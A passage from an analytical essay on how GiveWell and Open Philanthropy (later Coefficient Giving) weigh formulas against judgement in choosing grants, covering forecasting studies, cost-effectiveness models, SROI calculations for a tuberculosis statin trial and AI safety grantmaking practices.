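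An exchange under the GiveWell post shows how much a judgement can depend on how someone frames the question. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, estimated that half a billion dollars spent over a decade would bring the defeat of ageing forward by five years and save 200 million people, at $2.50 each. He was willing to let the final decision rest on intuition, but asked whether anyone could really believe that the money would hasten success by only two days, in which case saving a life would cost about as much as it does with bednets. Karnofsky found a very small effect easy to imagine, because the US National Institutes of Health had spent billions of dollars a year on cancer for decades and the disease might still be far from beaten.

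Dawes's evidence is less helpful when nobody measures the outcome. In every study in the table, somebody eventually did, which is how researchers know that grades and test scores predict success. Dawes still recommended a formula for cases such as choosing students who will flourish over a whole career, and complained that critics had given no reason to expect judgement to do better there. But he had no results from such cases, and charity usually has the same problem. GiveWell rarely learns how many lives a grant saved, so it can't confirm how well its criteria predict good results.

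His example of a public decision came from Denver, where the police wanted a more powerful bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers asked policymakers what mattered to them, and ballistics experts then rated bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. With equal weights on all three, the researchers found a bullet that the city council and the other parties accepted. It had more stopping power than the bullet then in use and was less likely to injure people. That makes it an improvement under any sensible weights, so the case doesn't show that equal weights were right.

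Weights matter more when options that are strong on one criterion tend to be weak on another. Suppose one scorecard counts the first of two criteria double and another counts the second double. If the criteria are unrelated, Dawes notes, the two totals still have a correlation of .80. In general, the correlation between the totals is (4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r), where r is the correlation between the criteria. It falls to .50 when r is −.5, and to zero when r is −.8.

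GiveWell's final choices were often of this kind. Deworming had a higher estimate than GiveDirectly's cash transfers, but GiveWell had more confidence in GiveDirectly. It would have dropped a charity much earlier if the charity had been weak on both counts. An equal-weight scorecard is therefore more useful for screening hundreds of charities, the use Todd had suggested, than for ranking the last three. The four universities that Dawes knew to use such formulas for admissions also screened applicants with the formula and left the final selection to people.

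None of this research supports ranking charities by DALYs averted per dollar. A mistake in one rating has a limited effect on a scorecard's total because the ratings are added, but cost-effectiveness estimates multiply their inputs, so an error in one carries through to the whole estimate. Karnofsky had allowed for this difference when he told Shulman that a formula could beat intuition without estimating every relevant quantity.

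### Showing forecasters a model's answer

Tetlock's team won the IARPA tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the team's lead over a simple average of the crowd's forecasts partly to better aggregation algorithms, and also to training, teamwork and putting the best forecasters together. This supports Shulman's view that formulas are good at combining forecasts, but it doesn't answer his question to Karnofsky, which was whether people do better once they see a formula's answer.

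A later IARPA programme tested a version of that question. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-month trial in 2019 with 547 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The researchers randomly assigned some to see only historical data and others to also see a statistical model's predictions, which were available for 177 of the 398 questions. They concluded that the predictions helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. On a scale where lower is better and one unit is a standard deviation, the mean score was 0.039 with the model and 0.051 without it. The difference was larger at the cutoff for the best quarter, which was −0.537 with the model and −0.472 without it.

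This loosely agrees with Karnofsky's guess about the best forecasters, but the skilled people in the trial weren't superforecasters, and they saw a projection from past data rather than a weighted average of human forecasts. His guess that most people would do worse has less support. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Those with either of two advanced assistants were 24–28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker assistant gave no numerical predictions. People benefited even from an assistant designed to be overconfident.

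People who do see a good model often use it poorly. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated that forecasters in the same IARPA programme gave their own prior view 86% of the weight on average and the model 14%. The forecasters also tended to choose models that agreed with their existing views, and only the best forecasters trusted the models when the models were likely to do well.

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) found a more extreme version of this in a small pilot. Her error score runs from 0 to 100, and always answering 50% scores 25. People without AI scored 14.7, while language models alone averaged 5.5. Of the 42 people who could consult a model, 24 mostly adopted its answer and scored 10.4. Nine used it to check a guess they had already made and scored 31.7, worse than always answering 50%. The other nine reasoned back and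 forth with it and scored 3.8, though their lead over the models could be chance. Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, so the way they used the model may not have caused the differences. Still, the result gives charity evaluators reason to be wary of using a model mainly to confirm what they already believe.

Benjamin and colleagues got their most accurate forecasts by giving a formula the last word. On questions with a clear series of past data, the formula gave a model's prediction as much weight as the predictions of eight average forecasters. Adding models at this stage improved accuracy by only 2–3%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than prediction markets, but combining the two was more accurate than using the markets alone.

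By 2026, the best AI forecasters were close to the best people. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Forecasters who overrule a machine therefore risk more than they did in 2013. But organisers can check the answers to tournament questions, so people can learn which forecasters and models to trust, whereas charity evaluators rarely have such records.

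### How GiveWell uses its models

GiveWell came to rely on its models much more than it had in 2012. In its December 2023 paper on uncertainty, GiveWell said it ranks programmes by its best-guess estimates. It expresses each estimate as a multiple of the good that the same money would do as cash from GiveDirectly. For example, a simplified model of bednets in Uganda gave 18 times cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27. In an earlier post, *How uncertain is our cost-effectiveness analysis?*, GiveWell gave the analysis a large role when it showed robust differences between charities, but warned that some results depend on highly debatable inputs.

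Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, wanted a stricter formula. If GiveWell funds the programmes with the highest estimates, it will tend to choose those whose estimates are too high by chance. Haber suggested ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure instead, such as the 20th percentile of each one's range. GiveWell declined because its staff already reduce doubtful inputs, so ranking this way would penalise the same doubt twice.

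Staff prefer to apply their judgement to the inputs. They noticed that their model cut the estimated benefit of nets by 59% in Chad to account for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The difference came from averaging very noisy test results. Another calculation implied that rotavirus causes only 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, against 36% in Bauchi in Nigeria. Staff distrusted this too, partly because a trial in India had found that rotavirus vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%.

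If a model estimates that one programme is 20 times as cost-effective as cash transfers and another 10 times, and staff don't believe the difference, GiveWell wants them to find the inputs responsible and revise any that seem implausible. It also wants them to question their intuition. This keeps the reasons for a change visible, but staff could keep revising a model until its results match their intuition. That would be close to the circularity Karnofsky described to Todd.

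Staff also ask what trusted experts think, whether the case for a programme makes intuitive sense and whether the charity is well managed, and they don't always convert the answers into the model's units. GiveWell defended this with its older argument for cluster thinking, and added that successful forecasters in politics and finance work in a similar way. The tournaments support only part of that defence, because combining many perspectives did improve forecasts, but the competing teams combined them with a formula. GiveWell conceded that relying on a single model may be more consistent, and consistency was a large part of the advantage Dawes's formulas had over experts.

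By Karnofsky's definition, GiveWell was still practising rational giving in 2023, because it had not committed to funding whatever its model ranked first. But it was much closer to quantified giving than in 2012, when it ranked GiveDirectly above a charity with a much higher cost-effectiveness estimate. By 2023 it ranked programmes on a common metric. It had also made calculation its main tool, which Karnofsky had advised against in his reply to Tiago.

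## How Open Philanthropy came to choose its grants

Karnofsky wrote the 2013 post, led Open Philanthropy while it worked out how to choose grants, and kept using similar reasoning. These facts suggest a connection, although no known Open Philanthropy document names the post as the source of its method. In April 2016, he wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to do as much expected good as possible but often couldn't put a figure on it. This was close to his position in 2013, though the kind of project he wanted to fund had changed.

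### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky called the new approach hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few very large successes make up for the failures. He compared two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so he considered them equally promising. He was even willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and suspected that much of the best philanthropy carries that much risk.

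Karnofsky's evidence was mostly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, by one biographer's account, was the sole funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. These cases show that philanthropy can have enormous successes, but not how often it does, because nobody has counted the similar projects that failed. Karnofsky admitted that he didn't know enough about such donors to say with confidence how to imitate them. He also argued that philanthropists are well placed to take these risks, since they don't have to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience.

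He then listed sensible rules that a donor looking for hits should not follow. A donor who requires strong evidence will mostly back ideas that other funders have already explored. A donor who defers to experts can't pay for the early work that might change the experts' minds. Staff also shouldn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because they might then avoid grants that are complicated to justify. Open Philanthropy's staff therefore recommended grants in internal documents, and other staff wrote the public versions once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. Karnofsky expected the public versions to leave many readers unsure whether a grant was good.

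Instead of these rules, Karnofsky relied on the knowledge of whoever was choosing. Staff looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable, and thought through the best and worst plausible results of a project. They tried to understand a field deeply or find someone they trusted who did. Karnofsky wanted few people to make each decision because he thought a compromise among many would produce defensible grants but rarely exceptional ones. In 2016 he and Cari Tuna still approved every grant, but he hoped to leave each cause to the staff member who knew it best. That person would question outside experts and answer Karnofsky's questions, without having to explain all of their thinking.

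In Karnofsky's 2013 example, a person buying a printer explained the choice to someone else in case they had overlooked anything. Hits-based giving keeps part of that check but makes it harder for outsiders to take part. Karnofsky acknowledged a further danger, that the insiders often knew each other. He shared a house with people who had similar interests, and some staff were friends of their advisers and grantees. He thought Open Philanthropy would lose some of its best ideas if it excluded friends' advice, so he asked staff to disclose their connections and look for opposing views.

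This is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's 2011 argument that donors should heavily discount high estimates with weak support. The case for a grant with a small chance of enormous success rests on the sort of estimate he had warned about. Carl Shulman objected in 2011 that Karnofsky's prior left no room for successes like the Green Revolution, and by 2016 Karnofsky was using the Green Revolution as his first example of such a success.

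His 2014 post on cluster thinking had also advised caution about unusual conclusions, but his ideal grant in 2016 was one that might sound strange at first. The 2014 post partly reconciles these positions, because it lets explicit reasoning take the lead when testing a novel idea would be valuable. A grant is often such a test, and if it fails, the funder loses a known sum and may learn something. This reasoning doesn't cover projects that might do harm. For those, Karnofsky asked staff to look harder for counterarguments before going ahead, and he rejected deception and coercion even to advance a promising idea.

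### A common unit and a bar

Open Philanthropy also came to quantify much of its work in global health and wellbeing. According to Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, Open Philanthropy at first avoided grants it expected to do less good per dollar than cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, which set a bar of roughly 100 to 1. Staff later developed a fuller system of back-of-the-envelope calculations, or BOTECs, which are rough models of what a grant will achieve.

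Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, explains the unit they use. One "Open Phil dollar" is the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Extra money matters more to poorer people, so staff value a rise in income like this, where ln is the natural logarithm:

value = $50,000 × ln((income + gain) ÷ income)

By this formula, a dollar for someone who earns $500 a year is worth about 100 Open Phil dollars, and doubling anyone's income for a year is worth about 35,000. Staff treat averting one DALY as equal to doubling someone's income for three years, or roughly 100,000 Open Phil dollars. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for another year of life, a twentyfold range. The choice of three years doesn't affect comparisons between health grants, but it can decide whether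 a health grant beats one that raises incomes. Karnofsky complained about this kind of guesswork in conversion in 2013, although anyone can now see the exchange rate and dispute it.

The result of a BOTEC is the social return on investment, or SROI:

SROI = yearly benefit × years of benefit × chance of success ÷ cost

For a new drug or vaccine, the years of benefit are how many years sooner it arrives because of the grant, since someone would probably have developed it eventually. Hickman gives a default of five years.

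In 2025 the bar was slightly above 2,000, which means averting a DALY for about $50. Coefficient Giving announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it was lowering the bar to about 1,000 because it expected much more money to be available in future. A grant with an SROI of 1,500 would have fallen below the bar in 2025 and above it a year later, even if the evidence for it had not changed.

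### Statins for tuberculosis

Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025), published under the organisation's old name, Open Philanthropy, describes a grant for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap statin, as an added treatment for tuberculosis. Staff estimated that 5.5 million people a year would be on the relevant treatment when the last trial ended, eight years after the grant. They assumed that 60% would take the drug and that it would cut their risk of dying from 6% to 5.4%, preventing about 19,900 deaths a year. At 27 DALYs per death and $100,000 per DALY, this comes to $54 billion a year in Open Phil dollars.

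Staff thought the grant would bring the drug into use one year sooner, so they counted one year of benefit. They put the chance of success at 40%. The trial itself cost $320,000, but they used a total of $7 million to cover later research and rollout:

$54 billion × 40% ÷ $7 million ≈ 3,000

More than a year later, they thought better guesses would have been 30% for the chance of success and three years for the speed-up. They also thought widespread use might take 18 years rather than eight, by which time fewer people would have tuberculosis. They said these changes would raise the SROI overall but did not publish a new figure. The table shows the changes in turn, and its last row assumes that during the ten additional years cases fall by 2% a year, the rate staff had used for the first eight.

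| Version | Chance of success | Speed-up | SROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 1 year | about 3,000 |
| Lower chance of success | 30% | 1 year | about 2,300 |
| Longer speed-up as well | 30% | 3 years | about 6,900 |
| Ten more years before widespread use | 30% | 3 years | about 5,700 |

The grant meets the funding threshold in every version of the calculation. Its estimated social return on investment (SROI) nearly doubles overall because staff changed their estimate of when the drug would have arrived without Open Philanthropy, a date nobody will ever be able to observe.

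Staff test their models by trying pessimistic inputs. For a grant of about $350,000 to develop a quick way to detect lead in paint, they estimated an SROI of 6,500 and found that it stayed above 2,000 when they made any single input pessimistic. But several inputs could be too high at once. The SROI falls to about 650 if the chance of success, the share of countries that adopt the method, its effects on large and small paint makers, and the credit due to its developers are all at the low end of the staff's ranges.

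Staff also record predictions about their grants and check them later. Hickman reports that a review of about 1,000 predictions found them fairly accurate but slightly optimistic. For example, events that staff had given a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time. Correcting for the same optimism in the statin trial would lower its original SROI only to about 2,700. These predictions are starting to provide the track record that GiveWell lacked in 2013. But they cover events that staff can observe, such as whether a trial succeeds, and staff can't observe the speed-up.

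By Karnofsky's 2013 definitions, this is still rational giving, though it uses many of the methods of quantified giving. Staff settle on one best-guess SROI for every large grant and generally try to keep all grants above the bar. They also consider the grantee's leadership and track record, and what they would learn from the grant, but they don't include these in the model.

Open Philanthropy doesn't use this metric for every grant. A group that raises money for effective charities has to bring in $2 for every $1 it spends, and one passed with an estimated $2.27. The farm animal welfare team has its own bar and its own way of valuing animals' welfare. The team estimated that one group's campaigns had improved the lives of 5.4 million animals, mostly chickens, after sharing the credit with other groups. The SROI figures don't determine how to divide money between chickens and tuberculosis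 patients, so someone still has to decide.

### Grants for AI safety

Open Philanthropy's grants to reduce catastrophic risks, especially from AI, remained closer to the approach of 2016. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from around the end of 2020, gives an example of the kind of success staff hoped for. In 1991 two foundations funded a group whose report examined the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Its authors briefed two senators and helped draft a law, and the programme created by that law had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

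A successful AI policy project might make things worse, which is mostly not a problem with bednets. Staff were unsure, for example, whether stricter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce the danger or favour countries with lower safety standards. They illustrated the effect of this risk with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If there is also a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units, at $50,000 per unit. Hits-based giving can therefore accept many more grants that achieve nothing than grants that do harm. At the time, staff had not settled on a threshold for grants of this kind.

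However, one staff member wrote in an online discussion that Open Philanthropy still did lots of expected value and cost-effectiveness estimates internally. But whenever this person examined a specific AI project, it seemed nearly as likely to do harm as good, so they mostly funded research and the training of new people instead. Another participant wished that Open Philanthropy would publish some of these estimates, since its public examples came from global health and wellbeing.

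Later AI grants also combined a bar with much judgement. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving promised to assess applications "holistically". It listed six main considerations without weights: the project's theory of how it would reduce risk, the applicant's track record and strategic judgement, and the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Cost-effectiveness here meant whether the budget was reasonable for the work, a much looser test than an SROI of 2,000. Yet Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that some good organisations lacked money because additional spending on them would fall below "our ROI bar", without saying where that bar was.

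Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, describes the work after two and a half years on the AI governance team. Grantmakers investigate proposals, often reshape them, and write recommendations for senior colleagues. They also look for gaps, propose new organisations and recruit people to found them. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) describes, for example, a researcher who asked him for $10,000 of computing time. After several conversations, Mendel made a $1 million grant, which led to a company that develops software verification. The founders told him they would probably have aimed much lower without the grant.

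Alexander Berger, who once filled in GiveWell's deworming spreadsheet, now runs Coefficient Giving. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that many of its best grants were far above the bar, and that the hard part had been finding a founder or helping to create an organisation. His example of an early bet was a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project whose first class had five fellows. It became MATS, a training programme that takes around 100 people at a time. A precise estimate would have been little help in finding that project. Like the historical hits, though, the example was chosen after it had succeeded. One reader of Muehlhauser's post wrote that another grant, to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

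The organisation has also reduced the time it spends on each decision. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports that its spending on technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and was on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. Staff had shortened their investigations, and a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the main investigator. They approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Karnofsky had hoped for this kind of delegation in 2016, but it leaves fewer colleagues to notice a mistake.

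Hazell saw staff reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, because nobody had time to evaluate them. The blogger Scott Alexander, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, found this hard to understand. He wrote that another funder hires people for a month or two, and they give millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and underfunded. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving could do it too, or it does harm and the other funder should stop. Muehlhauser replied that some of those grants might look worse to someone with more time and context, and that his own team needed staff mainly to plan and create new projects, which takes longer than judging applications.

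### Scores or expertise

The head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that closed in 2025 for lack of funds, wanted a much more formal process. He wanted funders to publish weighted criteria, score each application, and explain in writing whenever they overruled the total score. He had spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness funding, in which judges scored every application against published criteria. He looked up the people who handled AI safety grants at five large funders and found none who had made grants at a traditional foundation. When Open Philanthropy rejected his group, it praised the group's policy ideas and doubted its "political aptitudes", but gave no scores or benchmarks.

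As a rejected applicant he had a stake, but he was right that the weights were missing. His point about experience is weaker, because he had no evidence that staff from traditional foundations choose better AI grants. He argued that funders rarely learn whether a governance grant reduced the risk of catastrophe, which makes it hard for them to improve by trial and error. It also makes it hard to show that a scorecard would choose better, though Dawes's work suggests it would at least be more consistent. Since funders could still overrule the scores, his proposal would count as rational giving in Karnofsky's sense.

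A manager at another fund had once suggested to him something closer to quantified giving. Funders would rate projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, and compare them by cost. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would score 100. The manager later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. The advocate thought that even a rough order-of-magnitude estimate would be better than none.

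Other critics want more expertise among grantmakers rather than more procedure. A commenter on Mendel's post argued that most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers lacked a deep enough technical understanding of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The commenter guessed that hiring even one person with that understanding could double the amount of really well-directed money. Mendel called his team's strategy "currently underdeveloped" and said the team sometimes lacked the expertise to tell good proposals from bad.

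### A billion dollars for GiveWell

Coefficient Giving still funds well-tested programmes, which hits-based giving was meant to look beyond. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. The following month it announced its largest grant ever, $212 million towards a $276 million project to supply bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research.

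Its main reason for choosing GiveWell was quantitative. If one funder's bar is higher than another's, moving money to the one with the higher bar does more good at no extra cost. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell had lowered its threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. Coefficient Giving's new bar of 1,000 was equivalent to about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, so Coefficient Giving expected the additional money to bring the two bars closer together.

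Coefficient Giving gives individuals more freedom elsewhere in global health. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it invited proposals for new funds, each under one manager who is responsible for solving a particular problem and can approach it however they think best.

The leaders disagreed about whether the figures covered everything that mattered in the GiveWell decision. Berger saw some extra value in balancing the organisation's riskier policy and research grants with safer ones backed by stronger evidence. Otis Reid, who leads the global health and wellbeing work, thought the comparison of bars already accounted for this.
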